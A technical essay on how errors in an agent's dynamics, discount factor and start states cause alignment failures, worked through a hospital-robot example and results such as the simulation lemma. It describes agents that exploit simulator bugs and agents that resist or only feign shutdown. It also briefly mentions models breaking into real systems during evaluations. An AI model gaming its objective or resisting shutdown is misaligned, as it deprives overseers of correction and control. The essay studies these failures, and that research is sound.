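# Alignment failures from wrong dynamics, discounting and start states

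## The parts of a decision problem other than the reward

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the work concerns agents, which are programs that observe a situation, choose an action and receive a number, called the reward, for what happens next. Designers use the reward to express what they want, so when a capable agent does something nobody wanted, people usually suspect the reward. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), puts most such failures under two headings. One is reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on a reward that captures the designer's wishes badly. The other is goal misgeneralization, in which the reward in training was correct but the agent pursues a different goal once its situation changes.

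An agent's choices depend not only on its reward but also on what its actions lead to, how much later events count relative to earlier ones, and the situations in which it starts. Any of these can be wrong in training or in the agent's own model even when the reward is exactly right, and the agent can then skilfully do something unwanted.

### The six parts

The standard formal description of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define it as a list of six things:

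- S, the states, meaning the situations the agent can be in
- A, the actions open to it
- P, the transition dynamics: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action taken
- R, the reward, a number R(s, a, s′) for moving from state s to state s′ by action a
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1
- μ₀, the start-state distribution: the probability of each state in which the agent may begin

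"Markov" means that the current state and action suffice to fix the odds of what comes next; earlier history adds nothing. A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. To run a policy, draw a start state from μ₀, let the policy pick an action, let the dynamics pick the next state, and repeat. The policy's value is the expected discounted sum of the rewards along the way:

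V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

An optimal policy maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards. For a given policy, the dynamics and start states determine the probabilities used in that expectation, and the discount factor γ sets the weight of the reward at each time step. Changing any of them can change how policies rank, even if the reward function R stays the same.

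Because the discount factor γ is below 1, a reward loses weight with every step of delay, and the weights add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is a rough horizon, the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent, which is about 20 at γ = 0.95 and about 5 at γ = 0.8. Some agents instead have a hard limit and ignore everything past it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), points out that the computation most solution algorithms need also grows with 1/(1−γ), so problems with long horizons are harder to solve. A designer short of computing power therefore has a reason to pick a lower γ than their real concern for the future would suggest.

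Designers seldom train an agent in its deployment environment, where its actions have their real effects. They use a proxy environment, which may be a simulator, a learned model, a collection of training situations, or a written description. Formally, the two environments are MDPs that may share their states, actions and reward but differ in P or μ₀. A mismatch in γ is slightly different, because no measurement of the world reveals the right value. It counts as an error when the agent gives little weight to delays that its designer cares about.

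### One robot, three errors

Suppose a hospital robot carries a parcel from the store to a ward. Its reward is +10 for a delivery, −50 for a fall or a collision with a person, and −20 if the stock in the cold store spoils. Suppose too that these rewards exactly match what the hospital wants.

The robot can take the parcel to the ward by two routes. The corridor route takes until t = 4, but at t = 2 the robot crosses part of the floor that cleaners mop every evening. The detour through the cold store takes until t = 8, including two steps to close its door. If the robot leaves the door open, it arrives at t = 6, but the stock spoils at t = 30.

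| Plan | Slip risk 1 in 1,000, γ = 0.95 | Slip risk 1 in 5, γ = 0.95 | Slip risk 1 in 5, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 8.09 | −2.51 | −3.12 |
| Detour, door closed | 6.63 | 6.63 | 1.68 |
| Detour, door left open | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.60 |

If the true slip risk on the wet floor is one in five and the right discount factor is 0.95, the middle column is correct, and the robot should take the detour and close the door.

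Suppose the robot believes that the floor is dry, meaning only that the model it plans with puts the chance of a slip at one in a thousand. The left column then applies, and the robot takes the corridor every evening. A smaller error can have the same effect. With slip probability p, the corridor is worth about 8.15 − 53.3p, which is more than the detour is worth whenever p is below roughly 3 percent, so the robot will cross the wet floor if its estimate is anywhere below that threshold.

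Now suppose the robot's model of the building is entirely correct, but its discount factor γ is lowered to 0.8. The robot avoids the corridor, as it should, but leaves the cold-store door open. The penalty for spoiled stock is still 20, but discounting over thirty steps reduces it to about 0.02, far less than the value of the two steps saved by leaving the door open.

The last error is in the start states. The engineers began every training run in an empty corridor, nobody ever walked into it, and the robot learned to take the corner at full speed. On its first day at work, it starts among visitors. The value of a policy is a sum over start states, V(π) = Σ μ₀(s) V(π, s), where μ₀(s) is the probability of starting in s and V(π, s) is the value when starting from s. If a crowded corridor has zero probability under μ₀ and the robot never reaches it later in a run, what the robot does there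 does not affect V(π), so training does not correct it. Grand-Clément notes more generally that optimal policies need not take good actions in states that the start distribution never leads to.

Wrong start states mainly hurt agents that learn from experience, because they learn only about the states they visit. Most of the standard algorithms in Grand-Clément's notes return *uniformly* optimal policies, which are optimal from every start state. A planner that used such an algorithm with a complete and correct model of the hospital would therefore handle the crowd well even if μ₀ were wrong.

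### What it means for the reward to be right

In the contrasting case, the environment is correct but the reward is wrong, so the fix is to write a better reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents to control a car joining a simulated highway. The true aim was short commutes, but the reward was average speed. Agents with small networks let the car merge, while agents with larger networks parked it on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute, because the passengers on the ramp weren't moving.

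In the same study, the experimenters rewarded agents in the Atari game Riverraid for keeping a plane alive without shooting. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running. This reward was also a proxy, but the flaw was in the dynamics, so the solution is to fix the simulator.

Much of the literature does not separate faults in the reward from faults in the rest of the decision problem. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title phrase as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome, and it includes the exploitation of simulator bugs. Its example is a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) likewise lists exploiting a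 simulator bug among the degenerate solutions that make alignment a problem. This classification is reasonable if "specification" covers everything the designer provides, including the simulator, but it obscures which part needs repair. A designer who keeps adjusting the sliding robot's reward may be trying to fix the reward when the fault is in the simulator.

The phrase "correct reward" also needs care because whether two reward functions are equivalent depends on the environment. Skalse and Abate state that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by a positive scaling factor, a reshuffling of reward over time that depends on the discount factor γ, and a reshuffling of reward among possible next states that depends on the dynamics.

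In the hospital robot's simulator, where the slip risk is one in a thousand, a penalty of 50 per fall has the same expected value as a flat penalty of 0.05 per crossing, so the two rewards rank every policy identically. In the real corridor, the penalty for falls averages 10 per crossing, while the flat penalty is still 0.05. Holding the reward fixed and correct must therefore mean using a reward that attaches to outcomes and stays right when their probabilities change, as the hospital's original penalty per fall does and the flat penalty would not.

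### Where the wrong model can sit

The wrong slip risk could be in any of several places, and the remedy differs with the place.

The error may be in the designer's simulator or training situations. If the simulated floor never gets wet, a robot trained there may have no explicit estimate of the slip risk, only habits that worked in training. Engineers have to change the training of such a robot, because it contains no false estimate that they could look up and correct.

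The error may instead be in a model that the agent has learned and uses for planning. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) studies this with Shooter, a small video game in which a ship loses one point for each bullet it fires. One imperfect model of the game predicts each pixel of the next image from a seven-by-five patch of pixels around it. Such a model can generate images that never appear in the real game. Planning then requires a reward for those images, which no amount of data from the real game can determine. In the experiments, even a "perfect" reward function could lead to catastrophic planning failure when paired with a flawed model, while a reward learned to suit the flawed model's own predictions could plan well. This is a problem for any approach that tries to get the reward right first and correct the dynamics later.

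A system that infers what people want can also have the wrong model. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from observed behaviour using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. The common assumptions are that people choose optimally, or nearly so with some random error. Under either assumption, the system must also attribute a set of dynamics and a discount factor to the person. For example, a human porter might take the detour every evening because the corridor is wet. A system that assumes the floor is dry can explain this only by inferring that the porter dislikes corridors or enjoys cold stores. Its mistake about the floor makes the inferred reward wrong, and any robot that later optimizes that reward will be pursuing something the porter doesn't want.

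Assumptions of this kind are always somewhat wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that most methods assume exponential discounting, the γᵗ of the formula above, although a large body of behavioural research suggests that hyperbolic discounting, in which weight falls steeply at first and slowly afterwards, describes people better. They think it will never be realistically possible to remove all such errors. This matters because their sensitivity analysis shows that even very mild errors in the behavioural model can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

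A related problem is that people who write rewards by hand have to guess how the agent will respond to them. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the policy the agent derives from it fails to meet the user's expectations. In one of its examples, the user is confused about some buttons, and no reward function would both lead the agent to the desired outcome and look correct to that user. A designer's false beliefs about the environment can therefore corrupt the reward before the agent has done anything, which is one reason reward errors are harder to separate from other errors in practice than in theory.

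### Capability failures and alignment failures

Many failures, such as a robot falling over, have nothing to do with alignment. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly in a new situation, from malign failures, in which it stays competent but applies its intelligence to an unintended goal. These are more often called capability failures and alignment failures.

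Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the distinction testable in *Goal Misgeneralization*. Their criterion has three parts: the system can still do the intended task in the new setting, its behaviour does not fit that task, and its behaviour does fit some other task. The criterion does not require an inner desire or stored goal. One of their agents had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected so many penalties that it scored worse than if it had done nothing.

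A working test for an alignment failure is whether the agent is competently steering toward an outcome its designer does not want. The robot at the cold-store door fairly clearly is. It can close doors, but it leaves this one open every time because that serves a goal of quick delivery at the expense of everything later. The robot in the crowded corridor has failed in capability if it spins on the spot, and in alignment if it weaves expertly through the visitors at full speed.

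The wet floor is the hard case because the robot drives well, calculates correctly, and is trying to make a delivery, which is what the hospital wants. The robot is aligned by the definition in Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), which calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what the person wants. Christiano says an aligned assistant may not know enough about the world to foresee a bad side effect. On his view, better knowledge would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. He grants that a broader definition would be defensible, but thinks it would include less urgent problems with different solutions.

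In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) make a similar distinction between misalignment, where the system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, and mistakes, where it does not know. Their example of a mistake, which is like the wet floor example, is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. But they stretch "knowing" to cover any cause present in the system or its training process, even one the system could not put into words. For example, they would count it as misalignment if a stock-trading AI, trained with rewards for profit and punished for fraud only when someone catches it, came to "honestly believe" that its frauds were legitimate.

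On this view, whether a false belief counts as a mistake or as misalignment depends on where it came from. If the robot falls because nobody told it about the mopping, its fall is a mistake. If its camera picks up the shine of the water but training in a faulty simulator taught it to ignore the shine, the fault was in the training inputs, and the same fall would seem to count as misalignment. The question became practical in July 2026 with the incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), where AI models broke into real systems that they treated as part of an exercise.

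Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside as much less likely to cause severe harm, arguing that ordinary safety engineering handles them well when there is no adversary. That seems right for a power grid with one unlucky gap in its records. It is less convincing for an agent that searches through very many plans, because the plan it ranks highest is likely to be one whose value its model overestimates. This is called model exploitation, and it means that the errors that reach the real world are not a random sample of the model's errors.

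In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models the same task many times, usually at least thirty, and split the error into bias, which recurs on every attempt, and variance, which changes between attempts. High bias looks like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while high variance looks like an industrial accident. In the models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error as the reasoning got longer. The method detects incoherence but can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong belief, because a robot that crosses the mopped floor every evening because it underestimates the risk of slipping is as consistent as one that is trying to fall. Telling them apart requires putting the true slip risk into the robot's model and seeing whether the robot changes its route.

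## Theory: how wrong dynamics change the best policy

The hospital robot took the wrong route because of a single wrong probability. The most a planner can lose from such errors depends on their size and on how far ahead the planner looks. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002), gives the standard limit on this loss. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and needed to know how accurately it must estimate the transition probabilities before its plans can be trusted.

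### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh allowed a separate error for each transition probability. Later authors mostly use the L1 error, which is the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. If the robot slips with probability 0.2 but its model uses 0.001, the L1 error is 0.398, because the model's probability is 0.199 too low for slipping and 0.199 too high for staying upright.

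Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the state and action, and that every transition distribution in the model has an L1 error of at most ε. Write V(s) for a policy's true value from state s and V̂(s) for its value in the model. The lemma is then:

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1−γ)²), for every policy and every state s

The proof takes a few lines. The immediate reward is the same in both environments, so any gap must come from the next state. Let P(s′) and P̂(s′) be the real and modelled probabilities of moving from s to s′ under the policy. Then:

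V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) V(s′) + γ Σ P̂(s′) (V(s′) − V̂(s′))

The left-hand sum is the error from one step of wrong dynamics. The differences P − P̂ add up to zero, so subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. True values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so subtracting the midpoint leaves values of at most 1/(2(1−γ)) in absolute value, and this sum is at most γε/(2(1−γ)). The right-hand sum is the gap carried over from later steps, and it is at most γD, where D is the largest gap in any state. So D ≤ γε/(2(1−γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives the lemma.

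The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the result because a misdirected step can lose up to a horizon's worth of reward, and the policy takes about 1/(1−γ) steps at which this can happen.

The model's value estimate may be up to D too low for the truly best policy and up to D too high for the policy the planner chooses. The chosen policy's estimate is at least as high as the best policy's, so its true value is at most 2D lower.

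With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, no policy can be worth more than 10, and planning in the wrong model loses at most 0.9, which is a useful guarantee. With the same ε and γ = 0.99, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the lemma only limits the loss to 99. It therefore guarantees almost nothing for a planner that looks a hundred steps ahead with a model that is 99 percent right.

Part of the problem is that the lemma is too pessimistic. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, which soon adds up to more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the real and predicted distributions over states still overlap after t steps, which is at least (1−ε/2)ᵗ. The largest possible error in a policy's value is then:

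1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2))

For ε = 0.01, this gives 0.43 at γ = 0.9 and 33 at γ = 0.99, so planning can lose at most 0.86 out of 10 and 66 out of 100. This is an improvement, but 66 out of 100 is still a large loss. The bound for a single policy's value can't be tightened further, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it exactly. In one environment, a state gives a reward of 1 per step forever. In the other, the agent leaves that state with probability ε/2 at each step and gets no reward afterwards, which has the same effect as lowering the discount factor.

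A small variation shows how a planner could lose this much. Suppose an agent must choose between a job that pays 0.99 per step forever and one that pays 1 per step but has a 0.5% chance of ending permanently at each step. At γ = 0.99, the steady job is worth 99 and the risky one about 67. If the agent's model leaves out the chance of ending, the risky job appears to be worth 100, and the agent takes it. The model's L1 error is 0.01 in one state, and the agent loses about a third of the achievable value.

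The lemma also has a version for rewards. If every reward is wrong by at most ε, a policy's value is wrong by at most ε/(1−γ), so the horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears only once. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the rewards can shift a value by 1 point, while the same L1 error in the dynamics can shift it by 33. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is not severe compared with model error. That conclusion holds for small errors spread evenly over all states. The comparison has little bearing on reward hacking, which usually involves a reward that is badly wrong somewhere.

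### Why planners find the errors

The simulation lemma uses the worst-case error for every state, but a model's errors matter only in the states the policy visits. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, replaces the inequality with an exact identity that weights each wrong transition by how often the policy meets it in the model and how much the values of the possible next states differ. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma in which the model's error is averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the model.

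A model that is accurate in nearly every state can still lead to a bad policy, because the planner's choice of policy also determines which states the average is taken over. The robot's model could be right about every tile in the hospital except the mopped ones, and the best plan in that model would still run straight across the mopped tiles because the model is wrong about them.

Choosing the highest estimate favors policies whose value the model overestimates, so this is not just bad luck. Suppose a planner compares 100 policies whose true value is 0, and the model's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5. With 10,000 policies it will be about 3.9, even though the model is just as accurate, because the planner has more errors to choose from.

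If every policy is equally good, errors in the model make the planner's forecast wrong but don't make its choice worse. Errors do harm when the model is least reliable about the worst policies. Suppose 50 cautious policies are worth 0, and the model estimates their values with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.1. Another 50 reckless policies are worth −1, and because the model has little data on them, its errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 0.2 among the cautious policies and about 1.2 among the reckless ones. The planner will therefore pick a reckless policy more than 99 times in 100, even though the model correctly rates the reckless policies lower on average.

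This is the basic argument for expecting model exploitation, and the frozen plane in Riverraid and the robot that slid along the ground both fit it. Searching harder can still help. If true values vary as much as the errors do, and both follow a normal distribution, the policy with the highest estimate among 100 has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8, so the planner gets about half the predicted gain. An error that raises every policy's estimate equally does no harm.

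More data helps only if it comes from the right places. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents a second form of the lemma, which splits the error in a policy's value into one part from the model's inaccuracy on its training data and another from the difference between that policy and the one that collected the data. Optimization tends to increase this difference, because a planner can improve on past behaviour only by departing from it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that any improvement has to come from how people train simulators, since Lobel and Parr's result leaves no room to tighten the bound. Another response is to plan against a set of plausible dynamics, called an uncertainty set, so that one optimistic error is not enough to get a policy chosen.

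### States for which nobody defined a reward

So far the real environment and the model have had the same states. The flawed model in Talvitie's *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* also predicted screens that never occur in the real game of Shooter, which is why planning with it failed even with the correct reward.

Hitting a target in Shooter earns 10 points, or 20 for a bullseye. The reward function checked the screen for explosions at the three targets, which was the obvious way to implement these rules. But the flawed model could not draw explosions properly. When it predicted a shot hitting its target, the image was garbled, so the reward function detected no explosion and gave the shot no points.

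Talvitie repaired the reward by running the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. He trained the reward function to predict the real game's reward from the model's garbled image. The planner then did about as well as one with a perfect model. A theorem explains this result by showing that the error in a policy's value is at most the discounted sum of the differences between the rewards in these two parallel runs. The predicted states can be completely wrong as long as the predicted rewards are right. The proof covers only predictions in deterministic environments, made with actions that do not depend on the current state, such as random ones.

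The hospital robot could have the same problem. If its model blurred the open and closed positions of the cold-store door, it would predict a half-open door, and the hospital never decided what penalty that should carry. The repair also fits the reward to one flawed model, so someone who later fixed how that model draws explosions would have to train the reward again.

### Is a dynamics error a reward error in disguise?

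Talvitie's repair changes the reward to make up for wrong dynamics, which suggests that the distinction between the two may be superficial. In one sense it is. Let V*(s) be the best value that any policy can achieve from state s in the real environment. Add the following term to the reward for each action:

γ Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′)) V*(s′)

An agent that plans in the wrong model with this new reward will choose the policy that is best in reality, because the term replaces the model's forecast of the future with the true one. For the hospital robot, the same reasoning gives a penalty of about 11.7 points for each crossing of the mopped floor. The model underestimates the slip risk by 0.199, and a slip loses the robot about 59 points, 50 for the fall and 9 for the missed delivery. With this penalty, the corridor is worth −2.51 even in the dry simulator, so the robot takes the detour.

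But anyone who can calculate V* has already solved the real problem and doesn't need the simulator. The charge is also correct only for this floor, slip risk and discount factor. Like the flat penalty per crossing in the previous section, it no longer represents what the hospital wants.

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a correction that does not require V*. They imagine an ideal distribution over whole trajectories in the real environment, in which a trajectory's probability is proportional to its real transition probabilities multiplied by the exponential of its total reward. They then train the agent so that its trajectories in the simulator come as close as possible to this ideal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. This amounts to ordinary training in the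 simulator, with a bonus for keeping actions random and with the reward

r + log P_real(s′ | s, a) − log P_sim(s′ | s, a)

Where the simulator is accurate, the two logarithms cancel. The agent receives a penalty for any transition that is more likely in the simulator than in reality. The penalty is infinite if the transition is impossible in reality, such as walking through a real wall that is missing from the simulator.

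The method needs coverage, meaning that every transition that can happen in reality must also be possible in the simulator. Otherwise the agent may be unable to practise the best real behaviour. The method also needs information about the real dynamics. To get it, Eysenbach and colleagues had the agent take one real step for every ten simulated ones, and trained two classifiers to tell real transitions from simulated ones. One classifier took the state, action and next state as input, and the other took only the state and action. The difference between their outputs gives the difference between the two logarithms.

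They tested the method on simulated robots, so their "real" environment was a second simulation with a broken joint or an obstacle in the way. Agents trained in the first simulation without the correction did considerably worse than agents trained in the second. On three of the four tasks, the corrected agents matched or beat agents trained directly in the second simulation, with a fifth to a tenth as much experience there. For one robot arm, they left the correction out for the first 100,000 steps and only recorded what it would have been. The correction fell steadily, so the arm was learning to rely on the joint that would not work in the target environment.

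All these cases involve something that cannot happen in the target environment. The correction fails on the wet floor, where crossing without a slip is possible in both environments but has a probability of 0.8 in reality and 0.999 in the simulator. The penalty for crossing without a slip is therefore only log(0.999/0.8), or about 0.22. Leaving aside the bonus for randomness, this lowers the corridor's value in the simulator from 8.09 to about 7.9, which is still more than the 6.63 for the detour, so the robot keeps crossing. The correction measures how far the probabilities differ and ignores how bad a slip is. It also depends on the units of reward. If the hospital divided all its rewards by 100, its preferences would be the same, but the penalty of 0.22 would be large enough to make the robot take the detour.

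Eysenbach and colleagues prove that the corrected agent will be nearly optimal in reality if the policy that is best in reality gets about the same return in the simulator as it does in reality. The allowed shortfall from optimal grows with the largest possible return, so the guarantee is weak where a single event is very harmful.

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning via Domain Adaptation and Reward Augmented Imitation*, found another failure when they reversed the experiment, breaking the robot in the simulator and leaving the target robot intact. The corrected policy produced good trajectories in the simulator but performed markedly worse on the intact robot. The correction makes the policy's simulated trajectories resemble the best real ones, but the same actions lead to different states once the dynamics change. More data from the target did not help.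 The researchers got better results by training a second policy to reproduce the sequence of states from the simulator, whatever actions that took.

A dynamics error can therefore be written as a reward error, but the designer needs to know the real dynamics to work out the right reward. A designer who doesn't know that the floor is wet can't fix the robot by thinking more carefully about what the hospital values.

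### Whether an agent that shuts down will keep doing so

A bound on lost value does not determine which behaviour changes. An agent could lose 1 percent of its value by working slightly more slowly or by ignoring the off switch. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, ask whether an agent that lets itself be shut down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. They represent shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent cannot leave. They chose shutdown because an agent that seeks power for almost any purpose has a reason to avoid being shut down.

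To say what "similar" means, they use a bisimulation metric, which measures how differently two states behave. The distance between states s₁ and s₂ is

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [ c_R |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c_T W(P(s₁, a), P(s₂, a)) ]

Here c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The distance between states is d itself, so the definition is recursive. Two states are close only if their rewards are close, the states that follow them are close, and so on. The distance between two whole environments is the largest distance from any state in either one to its nearest counterpart in the other. The environments need not have the same number of states.

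Suppose that in the original environment every policy within ε of optimal shuts down, meaning that it reaches a safe state, in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is then some distance δ such that, in any environment closer than δ to the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal shuts down in at most N + 1 steps on average. This result requires the safe states to be isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from them. They first show that a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment corresponds to one within ε of optimal in the original. They then show that isolation keeps the transition probabilities close enough for the average time to shutdown to grow by at most one step.

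Without isolation the theorem is false, and their counterexample is an agent that plays dead. They add a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown and redirect to it every transition that used to lead to shutdown. The agent earns practically nothing there and normally stays put, but one of its actions gives it a small probability δ of returning to work at each step. As δ shrinks, the new environment becomes arbitrarily similar to the old one, yet an agent in it never shuts down. With δ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the false shutdown is within about 0.01 of the real one, on a scale with a maximum of 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent trying to leave would wait 10,000 steps on average, and an inspector who watched it for 1,000 steps would see nothing suspicious nine times out of ten.

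In this construction, no policy can reach the real shutdown because no transition leads there any more. The agent contributes to the failure by following an optimal policy that keeps taking the action that might let it out. The example is perhaps best read as a warning about off switches that don't fully turn things off. Gunter and colleagues note that digital organisms in evolution experiments have behaved similarly.

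The theorem has other limits, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The permitted δ may be far too small to cover any change of practical interest. An agent may resist shutdown for a while and still count as safe if it eventually stops. Any environment passes the test for a large enough N if every step carries a 1 in N chance of shutdown. The theorem also concerns policies that are nearly optimal in the *new* environment, and an agent that plans with a wrong model may not have such a policy. At γ = 0.99, an agent whose model has an L1 error of 0.01 can lose a third of the achievable value.

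Their result for language models avoids this last problem by holding the policy fixed. The states consist of the model's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent its input) and facts about the world that the model cannot see. The actions are the tokens (words or pieces of words) it can produce. Safety is now the probability of ever reaching a safe state, because a language model usually gives every output some small probability, so an absolute guarantee would be out of reach. The size of a change in the environment combines the changes in the transition probabilities with the shifts in the embeddings. The shifts count for more if the model's output is sensitive to its input and if there are many states.

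For sufficiently small changes, the probability of shutdown falls by at most the following amount per unit of change:

(1/(1−λ)) × (1 + 1/(1−λ)) × (number of safe states)

λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach shutdown. It is close to 1 when the agent tends to run for a long time before shutdown, so 1/(1−λ) acts as a horizon. This horizon appears squared in the limit, as in the simulation lemma. An agent that typically runs for about 100 steps has a λ of about 0.99. With one safe state, the limit is then 10,100 per unit of change, so a change of size 0.00001 could lower the probability of shutdown by about 0.1.

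Gunter and colleagues expect this to get harder as models improve. More capable models are better at distinguishing tests from real use, so their embeddings of the two will be further apart, which weakens the guarantee. Developers can measure directly whether that distance is growing.

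## Theory: the wrong discount factor or horizon

An agent that accepts shutdown can stop accepting it without any change in its environment, if someone changes its discount factor. Suppose an operator asks an agent to shut down. The agent earns 1 point per step for as long as it keeps running, and 20 points, once, for shutting down. Running forever is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), so the agent shuts down if 1/(1−γ) is below 20. Delay gains it nothing, because running for t steps and then shutting down is worth

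(1−γᵗ) × 1/(1−γ) + γᵗ × 20

which is a weighted average of running forever and shutting down at once.

In a second choice, the same agent can take a shortcut that earns it 1 extra point immediately but causes a harm that loses it 1,000 points a hundred steps later.

| γ | Value of running forever (shutdown pays 20) | Present cost of the harm (the shortcut pays 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10, so it shuts down | 0.03, so it takes the shortcut |
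| 0.94 | 16.7, so it shuts down | 2.1, so it avoids the shortcut |
| 0.99 | 100, so it keeps running | 366, so it avoids the shortcut |

The agent starts avoiding the shortcut once the discount factor γ exceeds about 0.933, and it stops complying with shutdown once γ exceeds 0.95. At γ = 0.9, it would accept a harm of up to about 37,600 points a hundred steps later in exchange for one point now.

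A designer who settled on 20 points while testing at γ = 0.9 would see the agent shut down every time. If a colleague later raised γ to 0.99 to make the agent plan better, the same reward would lead it to ignore the operator. One could blame the reward, since 20 points is enough at 0.9 but not at 0.99, whereas 2 points per step for staying off would beat 1 point per step for running at every γ. But few designers check their rewards against discount factors they don't plan to use. An observer who saw the agent shut down and wrongly assumed its γ was 0.99 would also misjudge its reward, inferring that shutdown was worth at least 100 points to it rather than 20.

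### What happens as γ approaches 1

The best policy can also switch more than once as γ increases. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork at which the best policy goes left for very low and very high γ, and right in between. For example, suppose the left branch gives 1 point immediately and 5 points two steps later, while the right branch gives 5 points after one step. Left is worth 1 + 5γ² and right is worth 5γ, so the agent goes right only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. A tester who tried γ = 0.2 and γ = 0.9 would see the agent go left both times and might wrongly conclude that γ makes no difference.

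In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy eventually stops switching as γ rises toward 1. If a policy always takes the same action in the same state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or cross only finitely many times, and there are only finitely many policies of this kind. So some policy stays best for every γ above the last crossing. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) restates the result by dividing the range of γ from 0 to 1 into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) defines the "Blackwell discount factor" as the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. This threshold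 is 0.95 for the shutdown choice.

Designers could avoid having to choose an exact γ by setting it above the threshold, but the threshold can be extremely close to 1. It would be 0.9995 if shutdown gave 2,000 points. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) adds that γ should not be too close to 1, because computers with finite precision then can't distinguish Blackwell-optimal policies from slightly worse ones. A Blackwell-optimal policy also need not be safe, since in the shutdown example it keeps the agent running forever.

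The threshold matters for language models that reason at length before they answer. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour shorter reasoning, and warns that if γ isn't close enough to 1, discounting may favour a policy that reasons more briefly but succeeds less often. If each token counts as a step, a model that is right 70 percent of the time after 500 tokens scores higher than one that is right 80 percent of the time after 2,000 tokens, unless γ is above about 0.99991.

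### Power-seeking and γ

The shutdown example used a hand-picked reward. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what optimal policies do across many possible rewards. They fixed the states, actions and dynamics, and defined a state's power as the best value an agent can achieve from that state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. They left out the reward for starting in the state and multiplied by (1−γ)/γ, so that power stays finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay forever or move to one other state and stay there has a power of 2/3.

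A simple case shows how γ affects whether an agent prefers to shut down. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a lobby with doors to three rooms, and it can stay in any room forever. The rewards for shutdown, the lobby and each room are independent draws from the same distribution. If γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, and shutdown beats the lobby half the time. If γ is close to 1, the lobby's reward hardly matters, and shutdown must have a higher reward than all three rooms, which happens one time in four.

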